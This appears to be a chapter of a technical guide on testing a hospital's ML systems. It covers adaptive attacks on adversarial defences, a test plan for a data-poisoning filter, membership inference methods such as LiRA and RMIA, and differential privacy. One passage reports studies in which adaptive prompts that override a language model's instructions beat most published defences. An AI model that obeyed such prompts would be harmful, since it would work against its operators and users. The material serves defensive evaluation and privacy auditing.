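A weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate against the one-step method but 45.8% accurate against 20 steps of PGD. Mądry and colleagues also criticise earlier work that claimed 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change pixels by just over 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier could achieve that result. Testers can check their own attack by increasing the permitted change. If the attack doesn't eventually succeed almost every time, it is faulty.

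A subtler error occurs when a defence hides the gradient by adding a step that makes it zero, random or misleading. PGD needs a useful gradient, so it fails even though inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker can still find them by replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, transferring an attack from a similar model, or using queries alone. RobustBench records the results of researchers' attempts to use these methods on three defences.

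| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the best known attack | What the better attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | A smooth approximation of the added step |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Inputs transferred from the model the defence was built on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Repeated attempts, including an attack that needs only queries |

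MeanSparse would rank first in the CIFAR-10 table if only AutoAttack counted, and Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack figures, calls it the most robust model. RobustBench ranks it second because the adapted attack lowers its score. The ImageNet leader in Bunzel's study also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may also be too high.

Many published defences have failed because their developers never tested them against adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of how the defence works. NIST cites one study that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a model's robustness.

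#### Adaptive tests of language-model defences

Defences for language models have repeated this history. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompts that try to override a model's restrictions or instructions. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against their defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario in their part of the study, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

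*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but on less evidence. The defence it describes stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks. Its developers then had a different language model adapt its attacks to the defence, and the coordinated attacks did not succeed in any of the 30 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true success rate of these attacks could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The developers also ran the test themselves, and Nasr and colleagues' results are a good reason to wait for an independent test.

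### A test for the hospital's data filter

The hospital should write down the terms of the test before anyone runs it, because people may be tempted to weaken the attack or lower the pass mark after a poor result. Someone who didn't build the filter should run the test. They need 300 false notes about invented patients, each with a wrong urgency level or a trigger phrase, and 2,000 genuine notes. The filter must not have trained on any of these notes.

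| Term | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Full: the filter's weights, threshold and training method. A second round allows only "accept" or "review" answers |
| Permitted change | Up to 10% of the words in each note. The wrong level or trigger must remain, and a clinician must still find the letter believable |
| Attack budget | 1,000 attempts per note by a program with gradients, 1,000 by one with queries only, and two days' work by a person who tries simple tricks |
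| Pass mark | No more than 20 of the 300 false notes get through by any method, and the filter flags no more than 20 of the 2,000 genuine notes |
| Retest date | Six months later, or earlier if the filter, its threshold or its base model changes, if its weights may have leaked, or if someone publishes a stronger attack |

The filter passes or fails on the full-knowledge round, because the hospital can't be sure that the filter's weights will stay secret. The query round shows how much protection secrecy adds while it lasts. If query attacks succeed more often than gradient attacks, the filter's gradients are probably masked, and the tester should repeat the full-knowledge round with a smooth approximation or a substitute model.

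The pass mark depends on how many poisoned notes an attacker needs. If 20 of 300 test notes get through, the hospital can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than 10% of the time on similar notes. To get 90 poisoned notes into the training set, an attacker would then have to submit about 900. At 20 corrections per account, that takes 45 nurses' accounts instead of five, and clinicians would see about 810 suspicious notes. A more skilled attacker could do better than the tester, so the limits on each account have to stay in place even if the filter passes.

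The pass mark for genuine notes ensures that the filter can't pass the test by flagging everything. If it flagged 1% of the hospital's 200,000 notes, clinicians would have to read 2,000 of them, which would take about 33 hours at a minute each.

Before accepting a pass, the auditor should have the tester run the same attack on a version of the filter without adversarial training. If the attack can't fool that version either, the test doesn't show whether the defence works. If the filter fails the test, the hospital can add the notes that fooled it to the training data with the correct label, "suspicious", and retrain it. The retest needs 300 new notes, because the filter may have just memorised the old ones.

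## Measuring whether a model reveals its training records

A filter that has memorised its training notes will respond differently to those notes than to new ones, and the hospital's main model may do the same. Anyone who can measure that difference can work out whether the hospital trained on a particular note. Before giving people access to the model, the hospital should measure how often this inference succeeds and which patients it exposes.

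### What presence in a dataset can disclose

The tester needs the note or a close copy, so the test can reveal only that the hospital used it for training. As with the cancer-ward notes, this reveals the diagnosis if every patient in the set has the same disease, even when the note doesn't name it. An insurer with a referral letter that mentions only tiredness and weight loss could learn from the model that the patient has cancer.

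Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried the attack on models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where the mere fact that someone is included is sensitive. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, point out that an attack that reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates their privacy, however many others it misses.

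### The membership game

Researchers define the test as a game between a trainer and a tester. In Carlini and colleagues' version, it goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a set of records from a larger population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer flips a coin. Heads means picking a record from the training set, and tails means picking one from the same population that the model has not seen.
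3. The tester receives that record with its correct label. The tester can query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The tester guesses whether the record was in the training set.

The hospital can play an equivalent game by flipping a coin for each note before training, then training the model only on the notes whose coin came up heads.

Most tests give each record a score and label it a member of the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members labelled as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members labelled as members. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The AUC summarises all thresholds in one number, the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

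A test's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a test is always right about 200 notes from patients with a rare disease and guesses at random about the hospital's other 199,800 notes. In the coin game it is right 50.05% of the time. A test that is right 50.05% of the time about every note has the same average but poses almost no threat to any patient. Carlini and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that testers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

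### One threshold for every record

The loss threshold, which classifies a record as a member if its loss is low, was right 60% of the time on an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right. The loss threshold is therefore reliable only for ruling out membership.

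Shokri and colleagues' method uses reference models, which they called shadow models, to learn how membership changes a model's behaviour. The tester trains these models, so he knows which records each one saw. He collects their outputs on members and non-members, trains a second network to tell the two apart, and applies that network to the target model's outputs. The network learns how outputs on members generally differ from outputs on non-members, but not how hard a particular record is to predict.

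Later methods set a separate threshold for each record. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this as a great improvement. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Test | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | The same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
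| Shokri and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| A 2019 method with a threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

Choosing a test by average accuracy would have ruled out the 2019 method, which has the lowest average accuracy in the table but finds several times as many members as Shokri and colleagues' method.

### LiRA: comparing two explanations for one score

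LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, is Carlini and colleagues' own method. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of the available records, so that about half the models have seen any given record. For a classifier, the tester takes the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label and converts it into a score,

φ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the resulting scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The tester fits one normal curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the scores from models that didn't. The tester then computes the target model's score and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

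Take one of the hospital's notes. Reference models that trained on it have scores centred on 3, which means they give the correct urgency level a probability of about 95%. Those that didn't have scores centred on 1, or about 73%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model scores 2.8, the ratio is

e^(−(2.8 − 3)²/2) / e^(−(2.8 − 1)²/2) = e^1.6 ≈ 5.

A score of 2.8 is about five times as likely if the hospital trained the model on the note as if it didn't. That is weak evidence, because 3.6% of models trained without the note would score at least that high. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the tester would need a threshold of about 4.1 for this note, and only 14% of models trained on it would reach that. If every note had these two curves, the AUC would be 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, even though the test would miss 86% of members at that false positive rate.

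The tester can reuse the same reference models for every record, but needs many of them. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their experiments, which was feasible because one small image model took six minutes to train. They also describe an offline version, in which the tester uses only models trained without the record and estimates how rarely such a model would score as high as the target does. With the same number of reference models, this version found at most 20% fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

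### RMIA: fewer reference models, more comparison records

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduce the number of reference models by making more use of other records. Their method, RMIA, first computes how much better the target model fits a record x than the reference models do on average:

α(x) = p_target(x) / average p_reference(x).

It then computes the same ratio for many comparison records z from the same population. The score is the share of those records for which α(x)/α(z) is at least γ, a chosen threshold no smaller than 1.

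Suppose the hospital's model gives a note's correct level a probability of 0.95 and the reference models average 0.76, so α is 1.25. If 990 of 1,000 unseen notes have an α of 1.25 or less, the score with γ = 1 is 0.99. Only about 1% of unseen notes would score as high, so a threshold of 0.99 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. With 1,000 comparison notes, the tester can't measure a false positive rate below 0.1%.

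With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 and offline LiRA had 0.53. With 254 reference models, both reached about 0.72. Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that RMIA is better with any number of reference models, but later work on language models doesn't support this. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that RMIA did better with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594) and LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against 0.658). A hospital that can train only a few reference models should try both.

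### What a positive result is worth

The likelihood ratio doesn't give the chance that a note was in the training data, because that also depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the chance that a positive result is correct is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Consider a test with 5% true positives and 0.1% false positives. If half the candidates are members, a positive is right 98% of the time.

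Now suppose someone has 10,000 letters from family doctors in the region, and the hospital trained on 100 of them. The same test flags about five of those 100 and about ten of the other 9,900, so only 34% of the flagged letters were in the training data.

A 34% chance is poor evidence for an accusation, but it may be enough to hurt a patient. The insurer in the earlier example can refuse someone a policy without proof, and the test has raised his suspicion from 1% to 34%. The hospital should therefore report how likely a positive result is to be correct at several values of π, including a high value for attackers who already have good reason to suspect that a patient is in the set.

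### Models that read each text once

For years, it was unclear whether membership inference tests fail on large language models because the models leak little or because researchers only had the resources to run weak tests. To run a strong test, Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, and used LiRA with 128 reference models for each target.

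In ordinary training, where the model reads each text once and sees about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC ranged from 0.547 for a model with 489 million weights to 0.699 for one with 85 million. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. Repetition raised the AUC of a model with 44 million weights from 0.620, when it read the whole dataset once, to 0.744, when it read half the dataset twice for the same total amount of training. But the second pass did not significantly improve detection at low false positive rates, so the higher AUC did not mean that the tester could confidently identify more members.

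Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one model. Of these, 713 were members and the other 287 were false positives. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to write it out. A model can therefore reveal that it trained on a text without being likely to repeat it, and a hospital that tests only for repeated text will miss this leak.

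#### A coin flip inside a real training run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of training on a document once within a published training recipe. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), releases its data and training code. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of AI2's training with the chosen documents inserted into the data. AI2's own run of that stage, on otherwise identical data, showed how the model would have behaved without them.

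The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model read a new document once. In 85.4% of pairs, training increased the predictability of the inserted document more than that of its partner. The effect is real but too small and too variable to identify individual documents. Even with AI2's matching run as the reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767 and found 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of candidates were members, 17% of the documents it flagged would be members.

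Evidence from several documents adds up quickly. The table shows how many matched pairs a test at the usual 5% significance level needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection.

| Reference for comparison | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
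| AI2's matching run | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a reference model, the loss had an AUC of 0.519. An outsider testing a private model would not have a matching run like AI2's, so the last row is close to a best case for these tests.

In the study, the effect on a document's predictability grew in proportion to the number of copies in the training data. At 1% false positives, the test found 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs. Repetition matters for patients because doctors often paste earlier text into new notes, so the same paragraph about a patient with a long illness may appear many times in the training data. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer website, which resemble many clinical notes in those two respects, were also easier to identify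 than long papers. With a threshold set for that website alone, the test found 52% of the posts.

Later training removed little of the evidence, with 89% of the average effect remaining after AI2's full recipe for turning the model into an assistant. But Banaei and colleagues studied only one model and one recipe, and they had not originally planned several of the analyses, including the one on collections.

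### Fine-tuned models

The hospital's model is probably more exposed than either of these studies suggests. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training and often repeats that smaller dataset several times. The hospital also started from a public model, so an attacker can download that model and use it as a reference that was not trained on the notes.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses the model before fine-tuning as its reference and trains no models of its own. The test looks only at the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's first choice of next token is wrong. At each one, it measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. The score is the total of the increases divided by the total size of the decreases. If the changes in a text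 are +0.5, +0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.8/0.1 = 8. If they are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4, the score is 1. Training on a text tends to raise the probability of its tokens even where the model still gets them wrong, so texts in the training data have higher scores.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 short pieces of news text. They compared LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, with training all the weights. The table shows the share of training records identified at a 1% false positive rate.

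| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA's protection depends on the data. On another set of news texts, the test identified 46.7% of members when a Llama-2 model was trained with LoRA. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also reported an AUC of 0.775 under cautious training settings, and its tests worked better when they used the public base model as a reference.

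These percentages don't transfer directly to the hospital. Ilić and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens and, at least for GPT-2, three passes through the data. The hospital has 20 times as many notes and may train on them only once. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) shows for a simplified model that the gap between true and false positive rates shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class. By that rule, the hospital would need four times as many notes at an urgency level to halve the gap, so rare levels would stay exposed even in a large dataset.

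Both the OLMo 2 and the fine-tuning tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to individual tokens. An attacker who has copied the weights can therefore run them as described, but a nurse who sees only a proposed urgency level can't.

### Tests that detect the wrong difference

Many published successes came from tests that took members from before the date the developer stopped collecting data and non-members from after it. The two groups therefore also differ in the events they mention, and a model may assign lower probability to the later text because it describes things absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues note that studies of this kind reported AUCs of around 0.8, while the same methods often barely beat guessing in a controlled game. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers that never used the model outperformed the best reported attacks on several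 such benchmarks.

The hospital would make this mistake if it trained on notes from 2022 to 2025 and used notes from 2026 as non-members. A new drug or a redesigned form would be enough to tell the two groups apart.

Differences in subject have the same effect. In the OLMo 2 study, training on scientific papers made other papers, which were not in the training data, more predictable to the model. That change was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with website posts, none of which the model had trained on, the test falsely identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more documents doesn't fix this error, because the predictability of every paper shifts in the same direction.

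Differences in file format can also distort a membership test. In one group of pairs, the inserted documents came from LaTeX source files and their partners from PDFs. Scores from a model that had trained on neither separated them with an AUC of 0.84. This suggests checking any membership test by scoring both groups with a model that has seen neither, and rejecting the comparison if the scores separate them.

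The same problem recurs in the more recent *G-Drift MIA*, in which Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) propose a test for someone who has the model's weights. The test takes one training step in reverse to move the model away from a record, then measures how much the model's internal state changes. They state that members and non-members must come from the same distribution, but their non-members are questions about later facts, or questions paired with wrong answers. A model can react differently to a wrong answer because it is wrong, so their results can't show how much of the test's success comes from membership.

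### Why a positive test is not proof of training

Authors and publishers who suspect a developer of training on their work have proposed membership tests as evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this evidence is unsound. To convince a court, the accuser must show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text, which requires knowing how the model would behave if it had been trained without the text. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and usually can't afford to retrain the model, so nobody can calculate how often the test would accuse an innocent developer.

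The usual substitute is to measure false positives on other texts that the developer can't have used. Zhang and colleagues show why this fails even if those texts are perfectly chosen. Suppose half of all training runs that exclude the disputed text still produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, while every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. A test that treats a loss of 0 as evidence of training would then have a false positive rate of zero on the other texts but 50% on the disputed one.

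An author could instead compare a published article with an unpublished draft. The two should be similar except that the developer could have collected only the published one. But readers quote and summarise published articles, and a model trained on those summaries will predict the published article better than the draft even if the article itself was not in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues also offer ways to get sound evidence that a model trained on a text. Before sharing the text, its owner can add a random string, such as a six-digit reference number. Later, the owner ranks all one million possible numbers by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If the model didn't train on the text and has no other connection to the number, the chance that the real number ranks in the top k is at most k in a million. This limits false accusations, but the method may miss many developers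 who did use the text, since a model may not memorise a number that appeared only once in its training data. A watermark works on a similar principle. Getting the model to reproduce a long passage is also strong evidence, because this would hardly ever happen by chance.

In the OLMo 2 results, 13 pairs were enough to detect training on a collection. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the document from each pair was chosen by coin flip, which is the kind of randomness they require for a valid test. A publisher who picks comparison texts afterwards doesn't have that randomness. The results do weaken the claim that outsiders can never estimate how a model would behave without a text. For a model with open data and code, a second training run with the data in a different order was nearly as good a reference as the exact match, so the obstacle is often secrecy or cost.

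The hospital can still test its own model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes an owner's audit before release from an outsider's claim that the owner may contest. The hospital knows which notes it used, can hold some back at random, and can train reference models with the same recipe. If a patient asks whether the hospital trained on his notes, it should check the hashes stored in its training records, which give a definite answer, rather than rely on a statistical test. A negative test result would be weak evidence that his notes were not used, because a test that finds 3.8% of members misses the rest.

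### A test for the hospital

The hospital should plan this test before the final training run, because it can't choose random non-members after training on everything.

1. **Hold back patients at random.** Choose patients whose notes add up to about 10,000 and keep all of those notes out of the final run. Splitting by patient prevents one person's copied text from ending up on both sides.
2. **Check the comparison.** Score the held-back notes and 10,000 random training notes with the public base model. The AUC should be between about 0.49 and 0.51. If it isn't, the groups differ in some way other than membership, and the hospital has to find out why.
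3. **Train 16 reference models.** Use the final run's recipe on random halves of all the patients, including those held back. Each run has half the usual number of notes, so together they cost about as much as eight full runs.
4. **Run several tests on the final model.** Use the loss threshold, Ilić and colleagues' test, LiRA and RMIA. The tester should have the weights, because an attacker might get them.
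5. **Confirm that the tests can detect a leak.** In a separate run, add 100 invented notes eight times each and leave out 100 similar ones, with a coin deciding which. If no test can tell them apart, a low score on the real notes means nothing. Delete that model afterwards.

The summary should give the AUC for the most successful test and its true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, the threshold depends on only ten held-back notes, so the real false positive rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.2%. The summary should also show how likely a positive result is to be correct if 1%, 10% or 50% of an attacker's candidates were members of the training set. It should give separate results for each department, for rare conditions and for patients with many notes.

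A reasonable pass mark is that no test identifies more than 1% of training notes at a 0.1% false positive rate. At that limit, a positive result would raise an attacker's suspicion that a note was used in training from 1% to about 9%. Between full tests, the hospital can track the ratio of the model's loss on held-back notes to its loss on training notes. Computing this ratio requires no reference models, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that it is strongly related to LiRA's success.

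#### Finding the most exposed patients

The hospital's model can do well on these figures and still expose a few people badly, so the hospital also needs a result for each note. About eight reference models were trained on any given note and about eight were not. The hospital divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation. In the LiRA example, this exposure score is (3 − 1)/1 = 2.

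With so few models, the score has an error of about 0.5. Even if no note leaked, about six of the 200,000 would reach 2 by chance and appear at the top of the list. The hospital should therefore use the first 16 models only to choose the 200 highest-scoring notes, then train another 16 and report the scores from those. In the second set, notes that ranked high by luck will fall back towards zero. The scores probably overstate the danger a little, since each reference model trained on half as many notes as the final one.

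A clinician should read every note that still scores 2 or more, together with the patient's other notes, and look for the cause. It may be a paragraph pasted into eight letters, a condition that only three patients have, or a name that the de-identification program missed. The hospital can remove the duplicates or the patient's notes and train again, but must then repeat the test, because other notes may stand out once those are gone. If many patients remain exposed, the hospital needs a defence built into training, such as differential privacy.

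The report to the hospital's management should state how many patients scored 2 or more, the highest score, and what those patients have in common. The list of names should stay with the records department, because an attacker could use it to choose which patients to target first.

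## Limiting membership inference: differential privacy and its alternatives

If the hospital removes its most exposed patients from the training data and retrains, other patients may become the most exposed. Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much any one record can change what training produces. The limit covers every record and every attack, including attacks not yet invented.

### What the guarantee limits

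Training involves chance, so the same notes can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ are stricter. δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 200,000 notes, a δ of 10^−7 would allow 0.02 such disclosures on average.

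The limit on membership inference follows directly. Take any test, and let S be the set of models for which it labels a particular note a member. If the hospital trained on the note, the chance of getting a model in S is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it didn't, that chance is the false positive rate (FPR). So

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The table applies this limit with a negligible δ. The last column shows the highest possible chance that a positive result is correct if 1% of an attacker's candidates are members.

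| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest chance that a positive is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula limits the true positive rate to 2,981%, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 100%. Exchanging D and D′ gives a lower limit, but it is still 99.97%. A model trained with ε = 8 may nevertheless leak very little, because the guarantee assumes an attacker who holds the weights and knows every other record. But the evidence that the model is safe has to come from tests, because the proof no longer provides any.

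Any ε up to about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) per note would ensure that the hospital's model meets its pass mark of a true-positive rate of at most 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Differential privacy doesn't hide general patterns. The model can still learn that weight loss and tiredness sometimes indicate cancer, and an insurer can apply that pattern to anyone, whether or not the hospital trained the model on their notes.

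### DP-SGD step by step

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It changes the ordinary training step as follows.

1. **Sample.** Each note enters the batch independently with a fixed probability q. For batches of about 4,096 from 200,000 notes, q is about 2%.
2. **Clip.** The program computes a separate gradient for each note and shortens any that is longer than a limit C, the clipping norm. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter gradients stay as they are.
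3. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights.
4. **Account.** A program called a privacy accountant combines the privacy loss from all the steps and reports ε for the chosen δ.

Clipping limits what one note can contribute, and the noise hides whether it contributed. If the noise is large enough, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps roughly doubles ε. In practice, a team chooses ε, δ and the length of the run, then uses the accountant to find σ.

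The privacy accounting assumes that an attacker sees every update, so stealing all the checkpoints reveals no more than the stated ε allows. But it doesn't cover gradients saved before the noise was added, or logs that contain patients' text. The accounting also has to match how the program samples the notes. If the program shuffles the notes and takes them in turn but the accounting assumes independent sampling, the reported ε may be too low.

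#### Choosing the settings

The hospital should choose ε before it sees any accuracy figures, by deciding which row of the table it could justify to a patient.

A low clipping norm C distorts the gradients, especially the longest ones, which tend to come from unusual notes, while a high C requires more noise. The hospital can compare several values of C on public or invented notes. If it compares them on patients' notes, each trial also leaks a little information about those notes, and the total ε should include it.

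Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient. With C and σ both at 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.016 for a batch of 64 and 0.00024 for a batch of 4,096. A larger batch also raises q, but for the same number of passes through the data, the reduction in noise usually matters more. However, the hospital would make about 49 updates in one pass instead of 3,125, so it might need several passes, each of which raises ε. Computing a separate gradient for each note also takes extra memory or time.

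#### The cost in accuracy

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how much differentially private training increases factual errors in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, and had it write articles from their titles. An automatic checker split each generated article into claims and compared them with the original article.

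| Version of GPT-J | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics were new to the model, and fine-tuning with ε = 8 did not measurably improve its performance on them. Human reviewers also judged the private model with ε = 16 to be less accurate than the non-private model. In the better articles, they found that the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

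Measuring only the loss would have missed this problem, because on the science topics the private model often predicted the text better than the non-private one and still made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to appear several times before a model learned it under private training. The hospital's model would therefore probably lose accuracy mostly on rare conditions. If only 40 notes mention a disease, the noise may obscure what they have in common.

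The hospital's task is easier than writing an encyclopedia article, because its model chooses among a few urgency levels and has ten times as many texts to learn from. The model may therefore lose less accuracy, but the hospital would have to train a differentially private version to find out.

### VaultGemma: private training from scratch

Private fine-tuning protects the hospital's notes but not the web text used to train the base model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model has 1 billion weights and was the largest openly available model trained this way at its release. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

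The run needed 2,048 of Google's AI chips and 100,000 updates, each on a batch of about 518,000 sequences. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, whereas the common rule of 20 tokens per weight would give a model of this size 20 billion. Sinha and McKenna (2025) add in the model's announcement that the noise makes training less stable.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
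|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, questions about social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe rather than from private training.

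They also tested whether VaultGemma would repeat its training data by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, allowing up to 10% of the text to differ. It never did, while every non-private Gemma model they compared sometimes did. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't rule out membership inference.

Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September 2026, which suggests but does not prove that nobody had released a larger privately pretrained model. Private fine-tuning is closer to what most organisations need. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models privately on their own data.

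### A guarantee per note or per patient

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single training sequence, not a whole document or person. The same document could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a short document that appears in seven sequences, the guarantee weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 14.

Patients with several notes have the same problem. Suppose the hospital trains with ε = 1 per note and a patient has ten notes. Removing them one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step and adds another δ. After k notes, the guarantee for the patient is

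ε_patient = kε and δ_patient = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

For this patient, ε is 10 and δ is about 12,800 times as large as before. A δ of 10^−7 becomes 0.0013, so even a test with no false positives could identify the patient 0.13% of the time. The larger ε weakens the guarantee more than the larger δ does, because at ε = 10 the guarantee barely limits membership inference.

The formula describes the worst case, but combining evidence from several documents does strengthen attacks in practice. When Banaei and colleagues pooled 20 documents, with AI2's matching run as the reference, the AUC rose from 0.767 for a single document to 0.990. Someone with ten letters about one patient could pool them in the same way.

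The hospital should therefore make the patient the protected unit. At each step, the program samples patients instead of notes, averages the gradients of each chosen patient's notes, and clips that average before adding noise. The reported ε then applies to all of a patient's notes together. This reduces accuracy more because there are fewer patients than notes. If the 200,000 notes belong to 80,000 patients, a batch of 4,096 contains 5% of the patients instead of 2% of the notes, so the same ε requires more noise.

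Even this guarantee can fail to protect someone whose information appears in more than one record. For example, a newborn's notes may describe the mother's illness, and the guarantee for the newborn's record doesn't cover the information about that illness in the mother's own record.

### Cheaper defences without a guarantee

Several cheaper measures make membership inference harder without adding noise.

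| Defence | What it reduces | Where the benefit shows | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Extra exposure from repeated text | Tests on single notes, including at low false positive rates | Unique notes, and the same history told in other words |
| Fewer passes | The difference between members and non-members | AUC, and less reliably at low false positive rates | Whatever the model memorises in one pass |
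| Early stopping | Memorisation after the model stops improving on new notes | Tests based on the loss | Unusual notes memorised before that point |
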